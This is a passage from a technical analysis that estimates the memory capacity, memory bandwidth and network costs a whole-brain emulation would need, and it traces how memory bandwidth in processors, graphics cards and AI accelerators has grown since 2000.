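These figures assume that the program fetches everything from main memory at every time step. If it calculates several steps each time it loads a neuron, the processor can simulate about 39,000 Brunel neurons in real time. This doesn't speed up the Simplified model, because its neurons exchange spikes at every step. Even with several steps per load, the processor can simulate fewer than four Reconstructed neurons in real time. It spends only about 60 percent of the time waiting for main memory, and the rest on arithmetic and moving data between caches. This agrees with the roofline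 estimate for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, in which arithmetic and bandwidth set about the same limit.

Cremonesi and Schürmann also calculated that if all the data fitted into the innermost cache, the Brunel model would run 34 times faster and the Reconstructed model 2.4 times faster. For simple neurons, nearly all of the time is therefore spent moving data. The study leaves out learning and the random release of transmitter, and it covers only one kind of processor, but it supports the forecast on whether bandwidth or arithmetic sets the limit.

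### Capacity

Dividing a processor's memory bandwidth by its memory capacity gives the number of times per second it can read its entire memory. For the H100 this ratio is 42. The ratio an emulation needs, if its synapses are event-driven, is roughly the mean firing rate multiplied by the bytes moved per event and divided by the bytes stored per synapse. In the reference case this is about one. The 12,500 H100s that hold the synapses could move 42 petabytes per second, but the emulation would use only about one petabyte per second.

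Estimating the machine's price from bandwidth alone would give a figure about 40 times too low for the reference case on H100s. Dividing the price of an H100 by its bandwidth and multiplying by a petabyte per second gives the price of 300 chips, but the machine needs 12,500.

Ordinary server memory suits the reference case much better. A server processor with twelve channels of DDR5, the standard type of server memory since about 2023, moves about 460 gigabytes per second. With a 64-gigabyte module in each channel, it holds 768 gigabytes, and its ratio of bandwidth to capacity is 0.6. With 32-gigabyte modules the ratio is 1.2, and about 2,600 processors would provide a petabyte of memory and 1.2 petabytes per second of bandwidth, leaving little of either unused. Each processor would have to perform about 0.4 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of the peak of the older Intel chip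 that Cremonesi and Schürmann studied.

The table gives the ratio that several versions of the emulation need, the number of H100s that would hold each version, and the number that would move its data. The machine would need the larger number of H100s.

| Version | Memory | Traffic | Ratio needed (per second) | H100s to hold it | H100s to move its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 1 PB | 1 PB/s | 1 | 12,500 | 300 |
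| High variant, with learning | 8 PB | 17 PB/s | 2 | 100,000 | 5,100 |
| Five compartments, ten steps per load | 3 PB | 20 PB/s | 7 | 37,500 | 6,000 |
| Five compartments, one step per load | 3 PB | 146 PB/s | 49 | 37,500 | 44,000 |
| Reference case at 100 times real time | 1 PB | 100 PB/s | 100 | 12,500 | 30,000 |
| 500 compartments, ten steps per load | 4 PB | 1,400 PB/s | 350 | 50,000 | 420,000 |
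| Clock-driven synapses, 1 ms steps | 0.8 PB | 800 PB/s | 1,000 | 10,000 | 240,000 |

On H100s, bandwidth becomes the limit once the ratio of memory traffic to memory capacity passes 42. Clock-driven synapses and very detailed neurons easily exceed that, and a five-compartment model just exceeds it if the program reloads each neuron at every step. A larger brain doesn't raise the ratio, because extra synapses increase both memory and traffic. On server memory the threshold is about one, so bandwidth limits nearly every version except the reference case.

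An owner of the 12,500 chips could use the spare bandwidth to run the emulation faster, in principle at about 40 times real time, which would cut the cost of an hour of emulated life by the same factor. Spikes would then have about 25 microseconds, instead of a millisecond, to reach another server, so the network might be the first part to fall behind. Alternatively, the owner could run about 40 copies of one person side by side from the same set of synapse records, each with its own neuron states, provided that none of them needed to form new memories. Neither option would make the first emulation cheaper to start.

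### Scattered reads

A ratio of one is right only if the processor uses every byte it fetches. The processor fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, called cache lines, and when records are scattered, part of each block goes unused.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 outgoing synapses, spread evenly over 1,000 servers. Each server stores ten of them in 80 bytes, which usually occupy two 64-byte cache lines. The server must also fetch a third line to find where that neuron's list begins, so it uses 80 of the 192 bytes it fetches, or about 40 percent. If the synapses were spread over 10,000 processors instead, each processor would hold one record and use only 8 of the 128 bytes it fetches.

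The same thinning of the lists has also strained memory capacity. In *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) rewrote the widely used simulator NEST to fill Japan's K computer, which then had the second-largest memory in the world. On a machine with 100,000 cores, most cores hold no target for a given neuron, and nearly all the rest hold one. NEST kept a list of targets for each sending neuron, and each list needed some memory beyond that for its entries. This overhead hardly matters when a list has hundreds of entries, but when nearly every list has only one, nearly every synapse adds the overhead of a whole list. With 2,000 neurons per core and 10,000 synapses per neuron, the program comes within 1 percent of this worst case at about a billion neurons.

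Kunkel and colleagues replaced the lists with a structure that takes up almost no memory when there is only one target. They also cut the record of a fixed synapse from 32 bytes to 16, and that of a learning synapse to 24. At around 100,000 cores, the new program needed less than a third as much memory as the old one. It also ran faster, which they attributed partly to the smaller records using the cache better and needing less bandwidth. The largest run filled 82,944 nodes with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses.

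Those nodes had 1.3 petabytes of memory, or about 117 bytes per synapse, even after this work. At that rate, a hundred trillion synapses would take nearly 12 petabytes. The reference case's petabyte therefore assumes software that needs much less memory per synapse than NEST did in 2014. Part of the difference is that NEST has to accept any network a researcher specifies, while a program written for a single emulation would not.

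NEST has remained a poor match for caches. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), NEST must frequently access essentially random places in memory to deliver spikes, and the processor can't predict these and fetch them in advance. Cremonesi and Schürmann measured the effect with all threads busy. Their processor needed 2.8 clock cycles to deliver one spike to a current-based synapse, enough time for its memory to move 128 bytes, which is sixteen times the size of a record in the reference case. Delivery to a conductance-based synapse took 45 cycles, enough time to move about 2,000 bytes.

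Each processor in the 2,600-processor machine would have to deliver 38 billion spikes per second. The Intel chip delivered about 0.8 billion. A newer processor with 460 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would deliver about 3.6 billion if it used that bandwidth just as inefficiently. In that case, bandwidth would set the limit, and the machine would need about ten times as many processors.

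HBM leaves more room for waste, but its bandwidth can also run out. If all 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum moved as much data as those in the Brunel model, the total would be about 136 petabytes per second, more than a hundred times the reference case. Most of the difference comes from wasted bytes and from faster firing in the NEST networks behind the Brunel model, which average 4.5 to 7.6 spikes per second. At 16 to 24 bytes per synapse, such an emulation would need a ratio of bandwidth to capacity between 30 and 80, a range that includes the H100's 42. So even for simple neurons, capacity is clearly the limit on an H100 only if firing rates are low or the software stores synapses efficiently.

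The best remedy is to give each server a compact piece of brain, so that a neuron's records lie together on a few servers. NEST instead assigns neurons to processors in turn, which spreads the work evenly but scatters the synapses as widely as possible. With compact pieces, a server that holds a busy region has more work than the others, and in a real-time emulation every server has to keep up with its own region's peak activity. Each server would therefore need some spare bandwidth, though probably less than scattering wastes.

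### Links between machines

Links between machines carry much less data than memory does. As *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* explains, simulators store each synapse on the machine that holds its receiving neuron, so only a notice of each spike has to cross the network. The receiving machine looks up the synapses in its own memory. A spike that affects 6,000 synapses may need only a few eight-byte messages. Learning adds nothing to this traffic, since the receiving machine already has a record of the spikes at both ends of the synapse.

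Andregg's talk supplies a price. According to Foresight Institute, he put networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second in 2023. If 86 billion neurons each fire once a second and each spike takes eight bytes, the brain produces about 5,500 gigabits of spikes per second. The cost then depends on how many servers have to receive each one:

| Servers that receive each spike | Link traffic (gigabits per second) | Cost at $10 per gigabit per second |
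|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55,000 | $0.55 million |
| 100 | 550,000 | $5.5 million |
| All 1,000 | 5,500,000 | $55 million |

The last row shows today's usual practice, in which every machine receives every spike and ignores those it doesn't need. That works on a small cluster, but for a million-dollar machine the links would cost 55 times the budget. At 100 servers per spike, they would cost several times the budget. Only the first row fits within the budget, and its links use more than half of it.

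These figures are too high because they include the cerebellum's many granule cells, which have few synapses and connect to cells nearby, so their spikes would seldom leave the server. Counting only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum lowers the cost to about $0.11 million if each spike goes to ten servers and $1.1 million if it goes to a hundred.

Nobody knows which of those is closer to the truth. In Lu and colleagues' model, 29 percent of cortical connections go to other regions, which is about 1,700 synapses for a neuron with 6,000. If these were spread at random over 1,000 servers, each spike would have to reach more than 800 of them. A few dozen seems more likely, because real axons end in clusters and a server would hold more than a cubic centimetre of brain. The price is also uncertain, since it's unclear from Foresight Institute's summary whether ten dollars covers the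 several layers of switches that a thousand servers need. Bursts of activity would also require links several times faster than average traffic requires. But a spike could take four bytes instead of eight, and network equipment has probably become cheaper since 2023.

Cremonesi and Schürmann found that network latency, the delay before a message arrives, was always the main bottleneck on large clusters. Network bandwidth never was, in any of their configurations. When they imagined a fixed-size network of neurons spread over more and more machines, a tenfold increase in memory bandwidth barely improved the Brunel model's performance, while a tenfold cut in latency improved it a great deal. For the simplest neurons, this seems to contradict the forecast's premise.

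The result depends heavily on how the machines exchange spikes. Cremonesi and Schürmann assumed a ring, in which each machine passes data to its neighbour until everything has gone all the way round. They measured at least 1.8 microseconds for each step, so a ring of 1,000 machines needs at least 1.8 milliseconds even when there is almost nothing to send. Kunkel and colleagues' networks exchange spikes every 1.5 milliseconds, so a ring of that size could not keep up with real time. If each machine sends its spikes directly to the machines that need them, a message doesn't have to wait for hundreds of others. Cremonesi and Schürmann call such methods essential for simulations at the scale of a brain. They checked their communication model on no more than 32 machines, so its predictions for thousands are a long extrapolation.

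The reference case supports the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory capacity is a main bottleneck, but their case for interconnect bandwidth is weaker. One of their reasons is that clock-driven simulations constantly update all neurons and synapses, but those updates happen in each server's own memory and never cross the network. They also cite Kunkel and colleagues' paper as identifying interconnect bandwidth as a key bottleneck, although that paper is about how to avoid running out of memory. Links could still be the most expensive part of a million-dollar machine, but that would be because spikes have to reach too many servers.

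### Ways round the limits

#### Regenerating the connections

Since capacity is scarce and arithmetic is plentiful, a program can save memory by regenerating connections instead of storing them, as Izhikevich's did in 2005. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex have since done this on a single graphics card. According to NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs*, they simulated a macaque's visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Storing the synapses at eight bytes each would have taken about 194 gigabytes, but the card, a TITAN RTX, has 24. In the model's ground state, one second of activity took 7.7 minutes to simulate, which is about 460 times slower than real time but 35 percent less time than an earlier run took on a supercomputer.

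The method relies on a random-number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. The program can discard a neuron's connections after each spike and regenerate them from the seed at the next one. But almost certainly no seed would produce a particular person's brain. A 64-bit seed can select one of about 2 × 10¹⁹ networks, whereas a hundred trillion synapses with only two possible strengths each have 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ possible states. The program could generate a typical brain and store how the individual differs from it, but if nearly every synapse differs, the list of differences is as long as the original records.

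#### Fewer bits per synapse

Compressing the stored records is more promising. Kunkel and colleagues' 16-byte record has two bytes for the target, four for the synapse type and the delay before a spike takes effect, eight for the strength, and two of padding. Storing the strength in two bytes would shrink the record to eight bytes with no padding, the size the reference case assumes.

The target's address can also take fewer bits if connections follow a pattern. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* treats random wiring as the worst case for memory, since it has no redundancy to compress. Real brains are wired less randomly. Suppose a neuron's 6,000 targets are all among its nearest million neurons. If the program lists them in order and stores only the gaps between them, the average gap is 167, and each target takes about nine bits instead of 32. With a one-byte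 strength and a few bits for the delay, a synapse might fit into three bytes.

Compression would cut the memory for the reference case to 0.3 petabytes, which about 3,750 H100s could hold. It would reduce useful traffic by the same proportion, so the ratio would stay near one and capacity would still be the limit on HBM. Traffic from scattered reads would not shrink, because the processor would still fetch 64 bytes to use three. Compression therefore works best with compact placement.

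#### Slower and cheaper storage

Flash storage, the kind in solid-state drives, is much cheaper per byte than either type of memory. A drive that holds 4 terabytes and reads 10 gigabytes per second takes nearly seven minutes to read in full. An emulation that stored its synapses on such drives would run at about 1/400 of real time at best, and in practice more slowly, because drives read blocks of several kilobytes. This would be useful for testing whether an emulation works at all, but it is much slower than what the forecast describes.

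#### Memory beside or inside the processor

Designers can also put small arithmetic units inside the memory chips. When a memory chip receives a request, it opens a row of a kilobyte or more, sends out 64 bytes and closes the row. A unit inside the chip could read the synapse records there and add up their effects, so only one total per neuron would have to leave the chip every millisecond. For 17 billion neurons with four-byte totals, the chips would send out 68 terabytes per second instead of 800.

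Such a chip would still have to open a row for nearly every synaptic event, but it could probably do so fast enough. A petabyte takes about half a million chips of two gigabytes each. If every chip has 32 independent sections and each section can open a new row every 50 nanoseconds, the chips can together open about 3 × 10¹⁴ rows per second, three times the rate of synaptic events in the reference case. Limits on power would lower this figure. The design is attractive because it would combine the capacity of ordinary memory with plenty of bandwidth, and scattered reads would matter much less.

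Existing brain-inspired machines have mostly put small memories next to simple processors. SpiNNaker, built for real-time simulation, links many low-power cores through a fast network, and researchers have used it to run a circuit of 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses. Cremonesi and Schürmann report that even with this design, SpiNNaker's designers found that each node's memory bandwidth strictly limits how many synaptic values it can read per time step.

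Other machines keep their synapses on the processor chip, which gives them abundant bandwidth but very little capacity. IBM's TrueNorth chip, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, a much larger system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 780 Hala Points would be needed to hold the reference case's hundred trillion synapses, so each could cost no more than about $1,300 for the whole machine to cost a million dollars.

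## How memory bandwidth has grown in commodity hardware

The forecast's third premise is that memory bandwidth per dollar grows at a steady rate. The best AI processors have doubled their bandwidth about every two and a half years. Server processors have taken about three and a half years per doubling since 2009, and consumer graphics cards nearly five since 2010. Prices have also risen, so bandwidth per dollar has grown more slowly than bandwidth per device.

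### Wires and rates

A device's peak memory bandwidth in bytes per second is the number of data wires between its processor and memory, multiplied by the bits per second each wire carries and divided by eight. Nvidia's GeForce 6800 Ultra, a graphics card from 2004, had 256 data wires that each carried 1.1 gigabits per second, for a total of 35 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090, from 2025, has twice as many wires, each about 25 times as fast, and reaches 1,792 gigabytes per second.

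Memory bandwidth has usually grown more from faster wires than from extra ones. Lecture slides hosted by the OpenPOWER Foundation quote a 1998 textbook by Dally and Poulton, in which the number of pins on a chip package grew 11 percent a year and the bandwidth leaving the package grew 28 percent, so the rate per pin grew about 15 percent a year. The same slides projected that a graphics chip's bandwidth would rise from 35 gigabytes per second in 2004 to 322 in 2014. Nvidia's GTX 780 Ti reached 336 in 2013.

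PCs and servers use DDR memory, which comes in plug-in modules. A DDR channel has 64 data wires in every generation, so each new generation raises only the rate at which each wire carries data. A channel of DDR-400 carried 3.2 gigabytes per second in the early 2000s. Typical fast modules doubled this with each generation, to 6.4 for DDR2, 12.8 for DDR3, 25.6 for DDR4 and 51.2 for DDR5. Server makers also added channels, from one or two in the early 2000s to twelve by 2022. Desktop PCs have mostly stayed at two channels since 2003, so their bandwidth rose only sixteenfold by 2024, doubling about every five years.

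Graphics cards use GDDR memory, whose chips sit on the same board as the processor, a few centimetres away. The short, fixed connections allow much higher data rates than plug-in modules do, up to 28 gigabits per second per wire on the RTX 5090, compared with 6.4 for fast DDR5.

HBM uses many slow wires instead of a few fast ones. Each stack connects to the processor through more than a thousand very fine wires in a slab of silicon beneath both. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list six generations of it:

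| Generation | Year | Data wires per stack | Gigabits per second per wire | Gigabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

For ten years, all of the growth in a memory stack's bandwidth came from sending data faster over each wire. HBM4 doubles the number of wires and runs each one slightly slower. Over the whole period, bandwidth per stack rose sixteenfold, doubling every three and a quarter years.

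### Why latency barely improved

All of these are forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. To read a bit, the chip connects a row of capacitors to long wires called bitlines, and amplifiers detect a small change in voltage, which takes tens of nanoseconds. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) explains that longer bitlines are slower because they have more resistance and capacitance. Smaller circuits would normally be faster, but manufacturers have mostly given up that speed to fit more capacity on each chip.

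Memory bandwidth can rise with little speedup in the storage cells, because once a row is open, the chip can take more bits from it at once and send them in quick succession. DDR chips fetched two bits per data wire at a time, DDR2 fetched four, DDR3 eight and DDR5 sixteen.

Between 1999 and 2017, the capacity of a DRAM chip grew 128-fold and its bandwidth 20-fold, while its latency improved by a factor of only 1.3, according to *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017). A survey of data sheets in *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) found that the main access times fell by only about 0.8 to 1.5 percent a year from 2000 to 2015. In a talk, Patterson (2004) showed the same pattern in earlier data for four technologies, including discs, whose bandwidth improved 120 to 2,200 times over 20 to 25 years while their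 latency improved 4 to 20 times.

A brain model can tolerate high latency by keeping many requests in progress, but it gains less from longer bursts. A DDR-400 channel had a minimum burst of 16 bytes and could in principle deliver 200 million separate bursts per second. A DDR5-6400 module has a minimum burst of 64 bytes and can deliver 800 million. The maximum rate of reading isolated eight-byte synapse records therefore rose fourfold, while peak bandwidth rose sixteenfold.

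### Three series since 2000

The table follows the leading devices in three markets. The bandwidths are theoretical peaks calculated from the makers' published bus widths and transfer rates. For processors, the capacity is the most memory the processor or its chipset supports, which is far more than most buyers install. The first two processors are for desktops and the rest are for servers.

| Series | Year | Device | Capacity (GB) | Wires × Gb/s per wire | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) |
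|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 2000 | Pentium III | 0.5 | 64 × 0.13 | 1.1 |
| | 2003 | Pentium 4 | 4 | 128 × 0.4 | 6.4 |
| | 2009 | Xeon X5570 | 144 | 192 × 1.3 | 32 |
| | 2012 | Xeon E5-2690 | 384 | 256 × 1.6 | 51 |
| | 2017 | EPYC 7601 | 2,000 | 512 × 2.7 | 171 |
| | 2022 | EPYC 9654 | 6,000 | 768 × 4.8 | 461 |
| | 2024 | Xeon 6980P | 3,000 | 768 × 6.4 | 614 |
| Consumer graphics card | 2000 | GeForce2 GTS | 0.03 | 128 × 0.33 | 5.3 |
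| | 2004 | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 0.25 | 256 × 1.1 | 35 |
| | 2006 | GeForce 8800 GTX | 0.75 | 384 × 1.8 | 86 |
| | 2010 | GTX 580 | 1.5 | 384 × 4.0 | 192 |
| | 2013 | GTX 780 Ti | 3 | 384 × 7.0 | 336 |
| | 2017 | GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 352 × 11 | 484 |
| | 2020 | RTX 3090 | 24 | 384 × 19.5 | 936 |
| | 2022 | RTX 4090 | 24 | 384 × 21 | 1,008 |
| | 2025 | RTX 5090 | 32 | 512 × 28 | 1,792 |
| AI accelerator | 2007 | Tesla C870 | 1.5 | 384 × 1.6 | 77 |
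| | 2010 | Tesla C2050 | 3 | 384 × 3.0 | 144 |
| | 2013 | Tesla K40 | 12 | 384 × 6.0 | 288 |
| | 2016 | P100 | 16 | 4,096 × 1.4 | 732 |
| | 2017 | V100 | 16 | 4,096 × 1.8 | 900 |
| | 2020 | A100 | 80 | 5,120 × 3.2 | 2,039 |
| | 2022 | H100 | 80 | 5,120 × 5.2 | 3,350 |
| | 2024 | B200 | 192 | 8,192 × 7.8 | 8,000 |
| | 2025 | B300 | 288 | 8,192 × 7.8 | 8,000 |
| | 2026 | Rubin | 288 | 16,384 × 8.0 | 16,384 |

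The figure for Rubin, Nvidia's newest AI processor, is Ma and Patterson's rate for one HBM4 stack multiplied by the chip's eight stacks. Nvidia gave a higher figure, 22 terabytes per second, when it announced the chip in January 2026. To reach that, each wire would have to carry about 10.7 gigabits per second.

An exponential curve fitted to each series gives these rates:

| Series | Years fitted | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
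|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2000–2024 | 28% | 2.8 |
| Processors | 2009–2024 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Consumer graphics cards | 2000–2025 | 23% | 3.3 |
| Consumer graphics cards | 2010–2025 | 15% | 4.8 |
| AI accelerators | 2007–2026 | 32% | 2.5 |
| AI accelerators with GDDR | 2007–2013 | 25% | 3.1 |
| AI accelerators with HBM | 2016–2026 | 35% | 2.3 |

With Nvidia's own figure for Rubin, the last doubling time falls to 2.2 years.

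The start year strongly affects the growth rates of the first two series. PC bandwidth rose sixfold between 2000 and 2003 because PCs moved to DDR and added a second memory channel at about the same time, so a series that begins in 2000 includes a period of unusually fast growth. Graphics cards doubled their bandwidth roughly every two years until 2010, partly by going from 128 data wires to 384. The number of wires then stayed roughly constant for more than a decade, so nearly all of the growth came from increasing the data rate per wire.

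Switching to a different type of memory can increase bandwidth by several years' worth of growth at once. Nvidia's best data-centre card with GDDR memory in 2016 had a bandwidth of 333 gigabytes per second, while its first with HBM, released the same year, had 732 (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). AMD's Radeon VII, a consumer card released in 2019, used HBM and reached 1,024 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's consumer cards took until 2022 to roughly match that with GDDR.

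Recent accelerators have also gained bandwidth by getting bigger. The H100 is a single piece of silicon with five working stacks of HBM, while the B200 joins two pieces in one package with eight stacks. The B200's bandwidth per piece is 4 terabytes per second, only about a fifth more than the H100's. From the P100 to the B300, bandwidth doubled every 2.6 years per package but every 3.7 years per piece of silicon. The faster rate is a poor guide to cost because two large pieces of silicon cost more to make than one.

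From the C870 to Rubin, accelerators' memory capacity and bandwidth both grew roughly 200-fold. An accelerator can read its whole memory between 24 and 60 times a second, with no clear trend over the 19 years. The ratio of bandwidth to capacity has therefore not moved closer to the reference case's value of about one.

### Published growth rates

The best-known figures come from *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. The doubling times are about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1 years. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold.

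For arithmetic, Gholami and colleagues compared different processors used for AI, from the R10000, a 1990s chip on which Yann LeCun's group trained an early network for reading handwritten digits, to the H100. For memory, they fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale to a series of standards that began with GDDR3, switched to HBM, and ended with HBM2E. A standard sets the data rate of each wire, but a device's bandwidth also depends on how many memory chips or stacks its maker attaches.

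Part of the growth in arithmetic speed comes from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold gain in computing capability. A brain model that needs 32-bit numbers can't benefit from all of the growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the doubling time for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at 2.3 years. For such a model, arithmetic speed has therefore still grown faster than memory bandwidth, but by much less than the 60,000-fold figure implies.

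Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured the growth of memory bandwidth in two sets of devices. Bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, with an uncertainty range of three to five years, across 47 chips used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. It doubled every 3.64 years across 1,948 general graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. The database behind the first set, *Machine learning hardware*, has since grown to more than 180 accelerators, but it excludes ordinary processors, so it can't show the trend in server memory.

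Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster growth among 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released between 2007 and 2025. Bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years across all of them, and every 2.7 years counting only each year's best performer. Two comparisons over shorter periods also show faster growth. Ma and Patterson say Nvidia's bandwidth rose 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, and *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026) calculates growth of 31 percent a year from the A100 to the B300.

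| Source | What it followed | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Memory standards | About 20 years | 2.9 |
| Epoch AI | 47 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 4.1 |
| Epoch AI | 1,948 graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 3.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | All Nvidia data-centre processors | 2007–2025 | 3.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Those with HBM | 2016–2025 | 2.9 |
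| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Best performer of each year | 2007–2025 | 2.7 |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?* | A100 to B300 | 2020–2025 | 2.6 |
| Ma and Patterson | Nvidia processors | 2012–2022 | 2.4 |

These estimates differ mainly in the devices they include. Epoch AI's data stop before the B200, but that is not the main reason for the gap, because the best accelerator's bandwidth was already doubling about every 2.6 years between 2010 and 2022, based on the figures in the device table. Bandwidth must grow more slowly in Epoch AI's set of 47 because the set mixes top models with lesser ones. The top model is seldom the cheapest per unit of bandwidth, so there is no strong reason to follow it alone when forecasting the cheapest way to buy a petabyte per second. A doubling time of about three and a half years seems fairer for devices in general.

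Links between chips have improved at very different rates. According to Epoch AI, the bandwidth of PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and its accelerators, doubled every six years, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. Nvidia's own links on the H100 carry 900 gigabytes per second, but only over short distances.

### Peak, sustained and total bandwidth

All of these trends use peak bandwidth, which no program sustains for long. DRAM has to pause regularly to refresh its fading charges, and it loses time when it opens new rows or switches between reading and writing. The usual measure of sustained bandwidth is STREAM, a benchmark that John McCalpin wrote in the 1990s. It runs simple operations, such as copying and adding, on arrays too large for the processor's caches, and divides the bytes moved by the time taken. Well-tuned servers typically reach 80 to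 90 percent of their peak.

If that percentage stays constant, sustained bandwidth grows as fast as peak bandwidth and the doubling times above still hold. But STREAM reads memory in order, which is the easiest case. A brain model that uses only 40 percent of the bytes it fetches, as in the example of synapses spread over a thousand servers, would get useful data at about a third of the peak rate. The forecast's petabyte per second should be useful bandwidth, so a machine built for scattered synapses would need a peak bandwidth of about three petabytes per second.

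Engineers who write about servers often warn that memory bandwidth per core has stopped growing. A chart in *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows it flat for Intel and AMD processors since 2018, because the number of cores has grown at least as fast as bandwidth. *Pushing the Memory Bandwidth Wall with CXL-enabled Idle I/O Bandwidth Harvesting* (2025) gives 3.6 gigabytes per second per core for an AMD processor with 128 cores and 2.8 for an Intel one with 144, or about 460 and 400 gigabytes per second in total. Flat bandwidth per core is a problem for a cloud company that rents out cores, but only the total matters for an emulation, which needs so little arithmetic that it could leave many cores idle.

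The world's total supply of memory bandwidth has grown much faster than the bandwidth of any single device. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI chips had a combined memory bandwidth of about 70 million terabytes per second by March 2026 (range 68 to 75 million), growing 4.1-fold a year. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's bandwidth by its estimated sales since 2022, covering five large designers. The total includes all chips shipped, some of which may never have been used. Since the bandwidth of a single chip grows by about a third a year, the rest of the growth, roughly threefold a year, must come from making more chips and shifting sales towards better ones.

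Seventy million terabytes per second would meet the bandwidth needs of 70,000 copies of the reference case, but at the H100's ratio of bandwidth to capacity, the same chips would have enough memory for fewer than 2,000. Enough hardware for the reference case therefore already exists many times over, and the open question is its price. Growth in shipments is a poor guide to price because it mostly reflects how much buyers have spent. It may even have slowed progress toward the million-dollar price for now. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used more than 90 percent of all HBM made in 2025, and says that demand exceeded supply and raised prices in early 2026.

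Bandwidth per dollar has grown far more slowly than bandwidth per device. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that bandwidth per dollar has grown about 5 to 8 percent a year for Nvidia's data-centre processors.

### Where further bandwidth could come from

HBM4 has only just reached the market. In March 2025, Nvidia said that a larger version of Rubin would follow in 2027. Each package would hold a terabyte of HBM4E, a faster variant of HBM4. That design joined four pieces of silicon instead of two, so part of its extra bandwidth would again come from a bigger device. *Can the Cloud Drive?* assumes that growth will slow after 2025 as chip technology matures.

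One limit on memory bandwidth is the length of a chip's edge, which engineers call its shoreline. The wires to an HBM stack leave the processor at the edge, and each stack takes up about a centimetre of it. Chip-making equipment can't print a piece of silicon much larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, which leaves room for about three stacks along each long side. To get more bandwidth, designers have to add another piece of silicon to make room for more stacks, or use finer or faster wires for each stack.

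Server boards have a similar problem. Dayo and colleagues argue that the boards have no space for more modules, and that the 288 pins of a DDR5 module are close to the practical limit. That may be too pessimistic, because newer modules read two groups of memory chips at once and interleave the results at a higher rate, which raises the Xeon 6980P's memory bandwidth from 614 to 845 gigabytes per second. AMD has announced a server processor, code-named Venice, with 1.6 terabytes per second. If it meets that figure, server bandwidth will have grown faster since 2022 than at any time since the early 2000s.

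Power is the other limit engineers name. Doubling the bandwidth doubles the power unless moving each bit takes less energy. Dayo and colleagues estimate about 10,000 femtojoules (10 trillionths of a joule) per bit for memory on a circuit board, 2,000 for HBM, whose wires are shorter, and 600 for stacked chips joined by direct copper-to-copper bonds. Ma and Patterson's figures for whole memory parts imply that a petabyte per second would take about 24 kilowatts with HBM4, 60 with LPDDR5 (the low-power memory used in phones) and 235 with DDR5. Eight HBM4 stacks at full speed would draw about 320 watts, which is a large share of a package's power, given that the whole B300 draws 1,100.

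Stacking memory directly on the processor would relieve both problems, because the wires could cross the whole face of the chip instead of only its edge. Ma and Patterson expect the main obstacle to be heat, since a stack has less surface to cool through. They suggest running the processor slowly, which would suit a brain model.

More bandwidth of this kind would do little for the reference case unless capacity also grew, and DRAM capacity is growing more slowly than it used to. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a single DRAM chip once quadrupled every three to six years, but that the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years. To add capacity, they propose high-bandwidth flash, a SanDisk design that stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes and read 1.6 terabytes per second, a bandwidth-to-capacity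 ratio of about three, which is close to what the reference case needs. About 2,000 stacks would hold a petabyte.

Flash wears out with repeated writing, so this memory would suit only an emulation whose synapses never change. It also reads data in blocks of about four kilobytes. A neuron's 6,000 synapse records fill 12 blocks if they are stored together. But if they were spread over more than a few dozen stacks, the unneeded bytes in each read would use up all the spare bandwidth.

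## What a dollar has bought in bandwidth and memory

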